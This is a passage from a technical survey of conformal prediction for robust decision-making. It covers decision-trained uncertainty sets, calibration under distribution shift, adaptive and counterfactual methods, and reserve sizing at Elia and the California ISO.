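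The convex network improved on the best untrained box by up to 42% and on the best untrained ellipsoid by up to 209%. These percentages overstate the gains. The loss is negative when the battery earns more than its penalties for wear and inflexibility, so a baseline loss can be close to zero, and dividing a moderate gain by it gives a very large percentage.

The portfolio problem used the same family of simulated distributions as Chenreddy and Delage's experiment. Yeh and colleagues chose some parameter values themselves because those values were not in the original paper. The table gives the portfolio's average gain, in the units of the simulation.

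| Set | 90% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid from the same network, fitted to the data | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Johnstone and Cox's ellipsoid | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Sun and colleagues' box | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| Ellipsoid trained on decisions | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Convex network trained on decisions | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Raising the coverage target from 90% to 99% did not reduce the trained ellipsoid's gain, but it cut the gain of Johnstone and Cox's ellipsoid by 18%. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment provided that a set with a suitable shape can achieve high coverage with little loss in decision quality. But Sun and colleagues' simple box came within 5% of the trained ellipsoid at both targets, and most of these figures have a standard deviation of about 0.1 across runs. The convex network was no better than the trained ellipsoid, probably because the simulated returns are roughly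 elliptical.

### When is there anything to gain?

Wang, Van Parys and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, prove that in one case training cannot help. Suppose the outcomes are normally distributed in each context, the loss is linear in them, there are no other uncertain constraints, and the aim is the lowest CVaR in each context. The best set is then the ellipsoid built from the true mean and covariance, with radius

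$$\rho=\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}.$$

For α = 10%, the radius is about 1.75, and with two assets the ellipsoid has 79% coverage. A forecaster who estimates the mean and covariance well and chooses this radius gains nothing more by training the set on the quality of decisions.

Training can help when the outcomes are not normal, when several uncertain constraints have to hold at once, when the decision-maker also cares about the average loss, or when the limit on risk applies over all contexts together.

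Wang and colleagues give a small example with several constraints, which can be applied to a grid operator who needs reserves in two regions that cannot share power. Suppose the regions' forecast errors are independent and equally large, but a megawatt of reserve costs four times as much in the second region. The operator wants at most a 10% chance of a shortage anywhere. An ellipsoid based on the covariance gives both regions a margin of 1.63 standard deviations. The cheapest plan that meets the 10% limit has margins of 2.13 in the first region and 1.37 in the second, which lowers the cost of reserves by 6.6%.

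Training on cost moves the risk of shortage to people who are expensive to protect. With equal margins, each region has a shortage on about 5% of days. Under the cheapest plan, the first region has one on 1.7% of days and the second on 8.5%. A guarantee for both regions together allows this shift, and the cost figure doesn't show it.

### Training under a CVaR constraint

Wang and colleagues do not ask for coverage at all. Their method looks for the set that minimizes a combination of average and worst-case loss, subject to

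$$\mathrm{CVaR}\big(g(y,z(x))\big)\le 0,$$

where g is positive if any constraint is broken or the loss exceeds the certificate. If the average of g over the worst 10% of cases is at most zero, these failures occur in at most 10% of cases. The training algorithm adds a penalty for violating this condition and raises the penalty until the sets comply. A separate search then adjusts the radius on validation data.

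All the experiments used simulated data and were repeated ten times. In a portfolio problem with ten stocks and loss limits for each stock and sector, training raised the average return from 7.3% to 9.0% and lowered the CVaR of the loss from 10.4% to 9.4%, compared with an ellipsoid fitted to the data. In an inventory problem with ten shops, it raised the average profit in the worst 10% of cases from 183 to 251. Tuning the trained inventory sets took over two hours, compared with less than ten minutes for the fitted ones.

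Some of the gain remained even with perfect estimates, so that part could not have come from better forecasting. When Wang and colleagues started from the true mean and covariance of the inventory problem, training raised the profit in the worst cases from 207 to 250.

They also tested a network without an uncertainty set, which predicts a single outcome and is trained on the quality of the resulting decisions. In a problem with two products, it had the lowest average cost but violated its certificate in 38% of cases, or 27% when the training also penalized CVaR. The methods with calibrated sets violated theirs in about 10% of cases.

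Wang and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for their method, but the guarantee requires far more data points than the uncertainty set has parameters. They call it "only qualitative" for their own experiments.

### Choosing among finished models

A simpler option for an organization that already has several forecasting models is to leave them unchanged and choose the one whose robust decisions lead to the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues mention selecting from a finite class of models as an alternative to their own method, which optimizes the set's shape.

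Choosing an uncertainty set by its size can give a different answer than choosing it by the quality of the decisions it leads to. In the reserve-power example, the single-width intervals are narrower on average than the separate-width ones (about 20 MW from end to end, compared with 21), so a statistician who prefers small sets would choose them. But their average cost is about 119, compared with 113 for separate widths, so an operator who compares decisions would choose separate widths. Most of the cost difference comes from stormy days, so the operator would need enough of them in her data to notice it.

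As with scores and set sizes, the easiest way to keep the guarantee is to choose the model on one part of the data and calibrate it on another. If data are scarce, the operator can use the method from Risk-Averse Calibration instead. For each possible outcome of the new day, she adds the day to the held-out data, chooses the best model on the enlarged data, and keeps the outcome if it lies in that model's set. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the days, so the guarantee still holds. But she has to repeat the selection for every possible outcome, and the final set may combine pieces of different models' sets, which can make the robust problem harder to solve.

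She could also accept a weaker guarantee. With 400 held-out cases and a single model, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the coverage measured on those cases is within 7 percentage points of the true coverage at every threshold. For 100 models at once, the margin is 10 points. Comparing many models therefore widens the margin only moderately, but 10 points is as large as the usual α.

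### Reused data and poor starting points

Wang and colleagues used the same validation data to choose the settings and to adjust the radius so that at most 10% of cases failed. In the ten-stock problem with 200 validation cases, the trained sets failed in 12.3% of test cases and the fitted ones in 11.4%. With 400 validation cases, the rates fell to 11.0% and 10.8%. One would expect this pattern from reused data, because reuse matters more when there are few cases and many settings to choose from.

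Yeh and colleagues recalibrate after training, but they also stop training when the loss on validation data no longer improves. They describe training, calibration and test sets but no separate validation set. If they also used the calibration data to decide when to stop, the guarantee would not strictly apply. Any effect on coverage was small, since the trained sets in the portfolio problem covered between 90.3% and 91.2% of test outcomes, against a target of 90%.

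The training problem is also nonconvex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Yeh and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when they trained on decision quality from scratch, so they first fit the network to the data in the usual way. For boxes and ellipsoids, they also kept a 10% weight on the ordinary statistical loss. Wang and colleagues' method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution either. In their ten-stock problem, starting from the true mean and covariance led to a lower average return (8.3%) than starting from a simple linear fit (9.0%). A bad solution makes the decisions worse, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate if the final calibration is done properly.

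### One set for one loss

A set fitted to the data can serve several users, while a trained set is designed for a single loss function. For example, training for the grid operator might produce a set with only an upper limit, such as "demand will be at most 106 MW". That limit would not help a colleague who buys gas in advance and loses money when demand is low. If the set has 90% coverage, the colleague's certificate is still valid, but it may be too high to be useful. If only the operator's certificates were calibrated, the colleague has no guarantee. The operator would also have to retrain the set if the price of a shortage changed.

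End-to-end training also exposes the uncertainty set to errors in the loss function. In the usual approach, a wrong price would distort only the decision. Chenreddy and Delage's training loss has another weakness because it takes the CVaR over all cases together. In the fifth section, this criterion made the operator wasteful on calm days.

### How do the methods compare?

The three groups did not test their methods against each other. Yeh and colleagues left out Chenreddy and Delage's method because it has no provable coverage guarantee, and Wang and colleagues did not compare theirs with either of the others. The papers also report different measures, such as average loss in one and CVaR in another, so their tables don't provide a ranking of the methods.

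Hu and colleagues' stock experiment, described in the previous section, is a partial substitute. Its end-to-end baseline had a somewhat lower average certificate than standard calibration, and Conformal Robustness Control had a far lower one than either. Most of the reduction therefore came from dropping the coverage requirement, although this comparison ranks the methods by their certificates, not by the quality of their decisions.

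## Does the protection survive when conditions change?

The finite-sample guarantees in the previous sections assume that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable. This assumption may no longer hold when an operator calibrates on last year's data and makes decisions for next year. Her options then depend on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | What the old data still show |
|---|---|---|
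| The mix of contexts | Storms become more common | How large the errors are in each kind of weather |
| The relation between context and outcome | A new factory raises demand in all weather | Little, until new outcomes come in |
| The outcome, because of the decision | A patient gets a different drug from similar patients before her | How past patients on that drug fared |

### When storms become more common

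If stormy days rise from 10% to 30% of all days, and the forecast errors on each kind of day keep their old distributions, the operator's single interval width of about 10.1 MW covers only 79% of days (see the fourth section). Days with a shortage rise from 18 to 39 a year.

Statisticians call this a covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* corrects for it by giving each held-out day a weight w(x), which is the frequency of its context in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones. Stormy days get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and calm days one of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The threshold is then the smallest q for which

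$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le q\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The new day's weight appears only in the denominator, as if its score were infinitely high. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose someone sees all n + 1 days but doesn't know which one is new. Under exchangeability, each day is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a day's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted share of scores below q replaces the simple count.

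With 99 held-out days, 10 of them stormy, the highest scores will almost certainly all come from stormy days. The threshold is then the third-highest score if the new day is stormy and the fourth-highest if it is calm. With unlimited data, the half-width would be about 19.4 MW.

| After the shift | Old single width | Reweighted single width | Separate widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all days | 79% | 90% | 90% |
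| Coverage, stormy days | 39% | 67% | 90% |
| Days with a shortage per year | 39 | 18 | 18 |
| Of these, stormy days | 34 | 18 | 5 |
| Average capacity held | 110 MW | 119 MW | 116 MW |

Reweighting restores average coverage but still leaves a third of stormy days uncovered. Using a separate width for each kind of day keeps coverage at 90% for any mix of the two, and it needs less capacity. But this requires defining the groups in advance, while weights can also handle a gradual shift in many variables at once.

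*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* used 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils and created a shift by sampling some test cases more often than others. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary calibration covered 90.2% of cases before the shift and 82.2% after it. Reweighting the calibration cases with the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split. The outcomes were real, but the researchers designed the shift and so knew the weights exactly.

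### Estimating the weights

An operator usually has to estimate the weights from a sample of contexts in the new conditions, but she doesn't need the outcomes. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) describes a simple method, which is to pool equal numbers of old and new contexts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a context the probability p of being new, the context's weight is p/(1 − p). A stormy day in the example would have p = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, which gives the correct weight of 3.

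Cai and colleagues use a slightly different threshold rule, which leaves out the new day's own weight. They prove that coverage then differs from 1 − α by at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}+D,$$

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest possible weights. D is the total variation distance between the actual future distribution and the one the weights imply, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With 99 held-out days, the first term is about 4 percentage points for the operator. If she expects 20% stormy days and gets 30%, D adds another 10 points. The actual loss in that case is smaller, since a half-width of 14.1 MW, right for 20% storms, covers 85% of days when there are 30%.

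Weights cannot help with contexts that never occurred in the old data, and rare contexts are a problem too. Suppose one of 99 held-out days had a heatwave, and heatwaves will make up 30% of future days. A new heatwave day then carries about 23% of the total weight, which is more than α, so the set contains every possible demand.

Even moderate weights make the threshold less precise. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

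$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

or about 68 for the operator's 99 days. This is too optimistic here. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the large-sample distribution of the coverage that one calibration sample leads to. For the operator, that formula gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 without weights. She would get the same precision from only about 35 unweighted days. Nearly all the misses fall on stormy days, and she has only ten of those, each with a weight of 3.

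Pournaderi also shows that estimated weights can give more precise results than the true ones. Suppose the operator knows that 30% of future days will be stormy. To weight each stormy day, she divides 30% by the share of stormy days in her sample instead of the long-run 10%. If her sample has too many storms, each gets a smaller weight, which corrects the imbalance. The standard deviation falls from about 5.1 to 4.5 points.

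The weighted method's guarantee is again an average over calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a high-confidence guarantee for a single calibration sample by setting the target coverage above the level the user needs, and extends this result to estimated weights and capped weights.

### Robust decisions outside the training distribution

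Cai and colleagues apply weighted calibration to robust optimization. They build boxes much as Sun and colleagues do, but use the weighted held-out cases to scale them.

The main test has a single uncertain cost per unit, which can be positive or negative. The optimizer picks a quantity between −1 and 1, where zero means doing nothing. Only the first context variable affects the cost, but in the new conditions the mean of every context variable rises by one standard deviation. The coverage target is 80%, with 1,000 cases for calibration.

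| Context variables | No weights | Weights from matching averages | Weights from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| 4 | 55% | 84% | 81% |
| 8 | 42% | 75% | 83% |

Without weights, coverage fell to about half the target. With the classifier's weights, coverage stayed close to 80%, including in the minority of cases where the first variable was negative (79% to 86%). The matching method did worse, perhaps because it needed so much computation that it was limited to 200 cases from each set of conditions.

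The good result with eight variables calls for some caution. Pournaderi's analysis shows that precision depends on the average squared weight. In this simulation, that average is about 7 with two variables, 55 with four and 3,000 with eight. Dividing the 1,000 calibration cases by that average gives effective sample sizes of about 135, 18 and less than one. The true weights would therefore be nearly useless with eight variables, and the classifier probably did well because its weights were less extreme. The table also has no margins of error.

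In two larger simulations, Cai and colleagues looked for the shortest path through a grid with 40 uncertain road costs and filled a knapsack from 20 items of uncertain value. Their method generally had a lower VaR than a fixed ellipsoid, Ohmori's nearest-cases method and the 2022 clustering methods of Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage. Reweighting lowered the VaR further. None of the other methods corrects for a shift, so the comparison was bound to favour Cai and colleagues' method. All the data were simulated, and only the mix of contexts changed.

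### When the relation itself changes

Now suppose a new factory adds 5 MW to demand every day, and the forecasting model doesn't know about it. The weather is the same as before, so every weight equals 1 and reweighting does nothing. Even with separate widths for calm and stormy days, the operator's coverage drops from 90% to 75%, and she runs short on 24% of days instead of 5%.

Weights can handle some changes of this kind if their structure is known. During an epidemic, the same cough is more likely to mean influenza than it was before, so the relation between symptoms and disease has changed, but influenza still causes the same symptoms. This is called label shift, and Cai and colleagues' method handles it by weighting past cases according to their outcomes. They estimate the weights by looking for the mix of diseases that best explains the new patients' symptoms. The change at the factory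 has no such structure, and the operator can learn about it only from new outcomes.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, uses those outcomes as they arrive. On day t, the operator builds her set with a working miscoverage rate α_t. Afterwards, she records e_t = 1 if demand fell outside the set and e_t = 0 if not, and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t).$$

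A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next set, while a hit raises the rate slightly. The step size γ determines how fast the rate adjusts.

The guarantee takes only simple arithmetic. If M is the number of misses in T days, adding up the updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\,(\alpha T-M).$$

Once α_t is zero or negative, the set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss, so α_t never falls below −γ. Therefore

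$$M\ \le\ \alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1}{\gamma}+1.$$

With α and α₁ at 10% and γ at 0.01, the operator has at most 47 misses in the first year. This bound does not depend on exchangeability, so it would hold even if a saboteur chose the demand each day.

But this limits only the long-run average, so the misses can all happen close together. After the factory opens, α_t has to fall from 10% to about 2.5% before 90% of days are covered again. With γ = 0.01, α_t takes about a month to fall halfway. With γ = 0.05, it takes about a week, but three misses in a row push α_t below zero, and the set then contains every possible demand for more than a week.

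The average also combines all contexts, so most of the misses can still fall on stormy days. Shortages can also rise while coverage stays at 90%. Before the factory opened, half the misses were days of unusually low demand, so she ran short on about 5% of days. Now the forecast is too low, nearly every miss is a shortage, and she runs short on about 10% of days. She could record failed certificates instead of misses and aim for 5%, since the same proof limits their number, but correcting the forecast would be even better.

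Adaptive methods also need quick feedback. A grid operator knows yesterday's demand, but a hospital that wants to predict five-year survival has to wait five years for each outcome.

### Guarding against nearby distributions

Another option is to prepare for a change before it happens. As *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* explains, robust optimization protects against the worst outcome in an uncertainty set, whereas distributionally robust optimization protects against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. In the contextual version, the decision-maker first estimates the distribution of outcomes in context x, for example from past days with similar weather. Call this estimate P̂ₓ. She then solves

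$$\min_z\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal B_\rho(x)}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(y,z)],\qquad \mathcal B_\rho(x)=\{Q:\ d(Q,\hat P_x)\le\rho\}.$$

The ambiguity set 𝓑 contains every distribution within a distance ρ, the radius, of the estimate.

A popular choice for d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The factory moves demand by 5 MW every day, so a radius of 5 is enough to include it. For the operator's loss, if demand has no upper limit, the worst case has a short formula:

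$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal B_\rho(x)}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(y,z)]=\mathbb E_{\hat P_x}[\ell(y,z)]+20\rho.$$

The worst distribution increases demand on days when there is already a shortage and each extra megawatt costs 20 units. This adds 100 units whatever capacity she holds, so it doesn't affect her choice. On a calm day, she still holds 108 MW and gets no extra protection, though her bound on the average cost rises from 110 to 210. After the factory opens, 108 MW costs about 124 on average, which is within the bound, but the best choice, 113 MW, would cost 115.

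If the distance instead limits how far any single outcome can move, the worst case is 5 MW of extra demand every day, and the operator holds 113 MW. Her choice of distance can therefore matter as much as the radius.

Both choices are up to the decision-maker or her analyst. Statistical theory can suggest a radius large enough that the set contains the distribution behind the data with, say, 95% confidence. But this radius protects against the error from a small sample, and it shrinks as old data accumulate, even if a big change is coming. Testing different radii on past years shows which would have protected against past changes. If the coming change is a new factory, the best evidence is probably the list of companies that have applied for a grid connection. Zhao and colleagues note that under suitable conditions such a radius, like the size of an uncertainty set, corresponds to a target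 for the loss, but the decision-maker can't learn from either number how large the next change will be.

A radius that is too cautious can also stop the decision-maker from acting. Cai and colleagues compare reweighting with a worst-case ball, an ambiguity set of normal distributions around the old one, just large enough to include the new one. The uncertain cost per unit is now the context plus noise, both with a standard deviation of one, and the optimizer can again do nothing. With an 80% target, it does nothing in 60% of cases before any shift. As the average context rises by two standard deviations, costs become clearly positive and the right decision becomes more obvious. Under reweighting, the optimizer then does nothing in only 12% of cases. Under the worst-case ball, it does nothing in almost all of them. (Cai and colleagues' formula gives 95%, but it understates the worst case,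 because the ball also contains distributions in which the average cost and the average context move in opposite directions.)

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ball. Reweighting assumes that the relation between context and cost is unchanged, which is true in this example. The ball also protects against changes in that relation, which accounts for most of its extra caution. But its radius was set from the true size of the shift, which a real planner wouldn't know.

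### When the decision changes the outcome

A patient's recovery depends on the decision, unlike demand for electricity. We write y(a) for the outcome that would follow action a. Hospital records contain y(a) only for the treatment each patient received, so a prediction set calibrated on them covers outcomes under the doctors' past choices. If a new policy selects different patients for surgery, the outcomes come from a different distribution, even if the patient population and the effects of surgery are the same as before.

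*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* explains why 90% coverage can fail for the treatments a hospital chooses, even if each treatment has its own set U(x, a) with 90% coverage over all patients. Suppose that among 100 patients, the drug's set is too optimistic for ten, the surgery's set is too optimistic for ten others, and each set covers the remaining 90. As in the optimizer's curse with estimates, a treatment looks best when its set is too optimistic, so the min-max rule may give the drug to the first ten and surgery to the second ten. Then 20 of the 100 patients have outcomes outside their sets.

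The paper therefore asks for what it calls policy-coupled coverage:

$$P\big(y(z(x))\in U(x,z(x))\big)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad z(x)=\arg\min_a\ \max_{y\in U(x,a)}\ell(y,a).$$

The set for the chosen action must contain the outcome of that action with probability 1 − α, where the sets themselves determine the choice. With this property, the certificate holds by the same two-line proof as before. The property is also weaker than coverage under every possible policy, but the paper proves that the best average certificate is the same under both requirements. (Neither is the same as action-conditional coverage, which must hold separately among the patients who receive each treatment.)

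The definition is circular, since recalibrating the sets could change the decisions. The paper's algorithm avoids this by fixing the policy first:

1. Fit a model of the outcomes of each action on one part of the data.
2. Use a second part to choose a policy, and keep that policy fixed.
3. In a third part, keep only the cases whose recorded action matches the policy's choice.
4. Weight each of these cases by one divided by the probability that past practice would have chosen that action in that context.
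5. Calibrate the sets on the weighted cases, in a way that leaves the policy's choices unchanged.

If past doctors sent one in ten patients of some type to surgery, each matching surgery case counts as ten. With these weights, the past doctors' patients represent a sample of patients treated under the new policy.

This works only if the past choices depended on nothing except the recorded context and chance. If doctors avoided surgery for patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the patients who had surgery were healthier than others with the same recorded context, and the weights don't correct for this. Coverage can then be too low, and nothing in the data would reveal it. The policy also can't choose a treatment that nobody in the same context received, because the weight would be infinite.

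The paper compares its method with Risk-Averse Calibration, which uses a single set for all actions. In a simulation with three actions and 30,000 cases, the older method fell slightly below its coverage target, while the new one met it and gave better certificates. The paper also used data from a real experiment that randomly assigned 64,000 customers to receive a marketing email or not and recorded whether they visited the shop's website. Risk-Averse Calibration had more coverage than it needed on these data and gave worse certificates. Ignoring the effect of the decision can therefore make a policy either unsafe or too cautious.

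The email test was unusually clean because random assignment meant the probabilities in step 4 were known exactly. The method also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on her own treatment. A route planner used by half the drivers in a city breaks this assumption, because its recommendations create congestion. Past trips don't show what happens when everyone follows the same advice, so reweighting them can't predict the result.

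### Which changes show up before the harm?

A change in the mix of contexts can be visible before anyone makes a decision. A hospital that opens a clinic in a new district can compare the new patients' records with those of its existing patients before treating anybody. The grid operator has to wait for the weather, but she can count storms before any shortages occur. If she raises an alarm at seven or more stormy days in a month, she will have a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months and an 84% chance of detecting a shift to storms on 30% of days in its first month. A context with no precedent is even easier to notice, but the operator has no data on how to respond to it.

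Contexts alone can't reveal a change in how outcomes depend on them. Pournaderi derives a test of whether only the mix of contexts has changed, but any such test needs outcomes from the new conditions. Those outcomes don't have to be harmful. The operator's average forecast error over nine calm days normally stays within about 3.3 MW of zero, and the factory would push it to about 5 MW, though two or three shortages would usually occur before she had nine calm days to average. If she looked only at shortages and waited for five in a month, she would have an 88% chance of noticing the factory in its first month. An organization can sometimes avoid even the first few shortages if, before relying on a new system, it runs that system alongside the old one and compares its predictions with what happens.

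Running the systems side by side doesn't work when the decision affects the outcome, because the old system's decisions still determine what happens. Someone has to try the new decisions, ideally on a small, randomly chosen group, where the harm is limited and the probabilities are known. None of this helps in time when a change affects only very rare events. If forecasts become unreliable only in the kind of storm that comes once in ten years, the operator's records will look normal until that storm arrives.

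## Has it made real high-stakes decisions safer?

Running a new system alongside the old one can show whether its predictions hold up, but not whether anyone is safer for relying on it. Three grades of evidence bear on that question:

- **Simulation on historical data:** researchers work out what a method would have decided in past cases and what those decisions would have cost.
- **Operational use:** an organization relies on the method for real decisions.
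- **Measured outcomes:** someone compares actual harm, such as power cuts or medical complications, with and without the method.

Operational use shows that a method is workable and that somebody trusts it. But an organization can use a method for years without finding out whether it reduces harm.

The X-ray, battery and stock-market experiments in earlier sections are all simulations. No published study appears to have measured outcomes after an organization adopted conditional robust optimization.

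### A week of grocery orders

One of the larger tests on real data simulates inventory decisions for Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. Zhao and colleagues used a public dataset with hourly records for 50,000 combinations of store and product, from 898 stores in 18 cities over 97 days. The context includes discounts, holidays and the weather. The records don't capture demand after a product sells out, so a neural network estimated it.

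A store decides in advance how much of a product to order on each of seven days. It pays for the goods, for holding unsold stock and for demand it can't meet on time. Zhao and colleagues trained three forecasting models on the first 90 days. The most accurate was a deep-learning model called the Temporal Fusion Transformer, whose errors added up to 29.2% of total demand. The figure was 30.6% for a simple linear model and 31.1% for a weighted average of similar past days.

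For the last seven days, the study kept about 7,000 relatively stable store-product combinations, used 500 of them for testing and calibrated on the rest. It also multiplied each actual demand in the test by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, to see how disturbances affected the plans. The table gives the average cost in the study's units.

| Method | 60% coverage target | 90% coverage target |
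|---|---|---|
| Best conformal set around the forecast | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Forecast only | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Set built from similar past cases | 53.3 | 63.2 |
| Fixed ellipsoid | 61.7 | 68.9 |

At the 90% target, the best conformal set lowered costs by 7.7% compared with the forecast alone. The two other kinds of robust plan cost more than no protection. "Budget" sets were the cheapest shape at every target. They limit the sum of the week's forecast errors, so demand can't be at its worst on all seven days at once. Costs also varied less with budget sets and ellipsoids than with the forecast alone. The conformal sets were closer to their coverage targets than the sets built from similar cases.

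The test favored the conformal sets more than real use would. They were calibrated on errors from the same seven days as the test, and a store ordering in advance could not know those errors. The random factor averages 1.1, so demand was about 10% higher than recorded, which probably helped plans that order more than the forecast. The 7,000 stable combinations also exclude the erratic products, for which protection matters most.

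Zhao and colleagues also tried robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable cost (see the sixth section). They set targets 5% to 40% above the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Plans based on a forecast could be certified for these targets more often than plans based on the historical distribution of demand, and they cost less on average. But the least accurate of the three forecasting models had the highest share of certifiable plans, so a more accurate forecast doesn't always make a target easier to certify.

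This is a simulation, and its stakes are commercial. A bad order leads to spoiled vegetables or an empty shelf.

### Electricity reserves in Belgium

Grid operators use learned, context-dependent limits in daily work, for a decision much like the one in the reserve-power example. Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage grid, must decide how much capacity to keep available to correct imbalances between supply and demand. Elia's *Dynamic sizing of FRR needs* (2017) describes the old method, which set the requirement once a year for the following year. That method combined past imbalances, the forecast errors expected from new wind and solar plants, and power plant failures.

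Daily sizing had replaced this method by 2020, when Elia (2020) described daily sizing as already implemented. Elia (2022) confirms that the operator sizes these reserves each day based on the risks it expects. The software company N-SIDE says that Elia uses its tool. *Dimensioning of balancing capacity*, by N-SIDE, lists the tool's inputs, which include power plant schedules and forecasts of demand, wind, sunshine and temperature. The tool combines machine learning with random simulations to predict the risk for each hour of the next day.

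Elia (2023) describes the algorithms in an annex, including k-means, a standard way of sorting data into clusters. The approach resembles the clustering method of Chenreddy and colleagues (2022). But clustering and simulation alone don't provide the finite-sample guarantee that conformal calibration does.

### Electricity reserves in California

The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, estimates its reserve needs with quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the forecast error as a function of the context, using the pinball loss from the fourth section. According to its training slides, *Imbalance reserve requirements data on OASIS* (2025), the operator first fits percentiles for the separate components, such as wind and solar power, and then for net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar output.

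The operator tested the new method on past data before adopting it. *Quantile Regression Approach* (Zhou, 2020) used four measures, including coverage, to compare it with the existing method, which took percentiles from a histogram of past errors. In a later simulation, reported in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* (Zhou, 2022), the new method had similar coverage and a lower average requirement.

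The operator began using mosaic quantile regression in February 2023 for the flexible ramping product, capacity that can change its output quickly. Nine months later, the operator's market monitoring department published *Review of the mosaic quantile regression* (Jeong, 2023), which includes a chapter on technical errors in the method. In *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, Motley (2024) told the operator's governing bodies that staff were working towards improvements that year.

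A second use began on May 1, 2026, when the operator opened a day-ahead market with the utility PacifiCorp (CAISO, *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report*, 2026). In this market, the operator buys "imbalance reserves" to cover errors in the day-ahead forecast. Upward reserves for California's own area cost about $1.7 million a month in May and June (CAISO, *Monthly EDAM Performance Report*, 2026). *Department of Market Monitoring update* (Hildebrandt, 2026) shows that reserve requirements were highest around sunrise and sunset, when solar output changes fastest and is hardest to predict.

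The coverage target for these reserves is 97.5%. Even if the operator meets it exactly, the need for upward reserves will exceed the requirement in about 219 hours a year. Quantile regression matches the target closely on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data. CAISO's *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025) reports that coverage moved away from the target in several areas when staff tried other ways of selecting past data.

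There is also a dispute about how much reserve to buy. In its *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting*, the energy-storage trade group CESA argues that reduced requirements and looser settings at launch make the reserves less effective. CESA has a financial interest, because storage companies can be paid to provide reserves.

### Why nobody knows whether the grids are safer

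Both programs were promoted mainly as ways to reduce reserves rather than to improve safety. Elia says it developed daily sizing to minimize reserve needs as wind and solar power grow, and in the California simulation, similar coverage required less capacity. If both programs work as intended, they provide about the same protection at a lower cost.

They could still reduce harm by moving capacity to the hours that need it. In the reserve-power example, separate widths for calm and stormy days cut the average amount of missing power by more than two thirds without changing the number of shortages. An operator could check for this by comparing the size of its shortages before and after the change. Neither Elia nor the California ISO appears to have published such a comparison.

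It would be hard to show that a method makes the worst events less likely. Suppose a grid averages one serious power cut every five years, and a new method prevents all of them. The operator would need 15 years without a serious power cut before the probability of such a run happening by chance fell to 5%. Other things would change during that time. California, for example, introduced its new reserves and its new day-ahead market on the same day, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects.

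Engineers have also used data from the grid operator ISO New England to simulate robust unit commitment, which decides a day ahead which power plants to start.

### Too few severe cases in medicine

Proton therapy is probably the best-known use of robust optimization in medicine. Planners choose beams that still deliver an acceptable dose if the patient lies slightly off position or the protons stop a little too early or too late. They usually fix the allowances for these errors in advance rather than learning them from each patient's context. Good results would support robust planning in general but wouldn't show that learned uncertainty sets make treatment safer.

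Researchers have tested learned sets on medical images, again in simulations. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that builds prediction sets and chooses actions to limit severe errors. The method then checks whether there are enough data to support a claim about the error rate, and if not, gives only a descriptive report. With a limit of 5%, the data supported overall claims for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. With a limit of 1%, they supported no claim in any of the three settings. There were so few severe cases that even zero errors would not have been enough.

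Even if a method makes no errors, it takes 59 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in ten such claims at once would need up to 104 severe cases per claim for the 5% limit, or up to 528 for the 1% limit.

Conformal calibration can hide this problem because its average guarantee holds for any sample size. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. With nine held-out patients, the minimum for a 90% target, there is a 13% chance that a hospital's actual coverage is below 80%. The paper still describes the method as valuable when the calibration set is large and the guarantee applies to the particular set a hospital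 has.

### Checking a plan that a person has made

In hospitals and control rooms, a person usually makes the final decision and may already have a plan in mind. In *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment*, Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2025) propose a method called CREDO that checks such a plan by estimating the probability that it will turn out to be the best one once the outcome is known.

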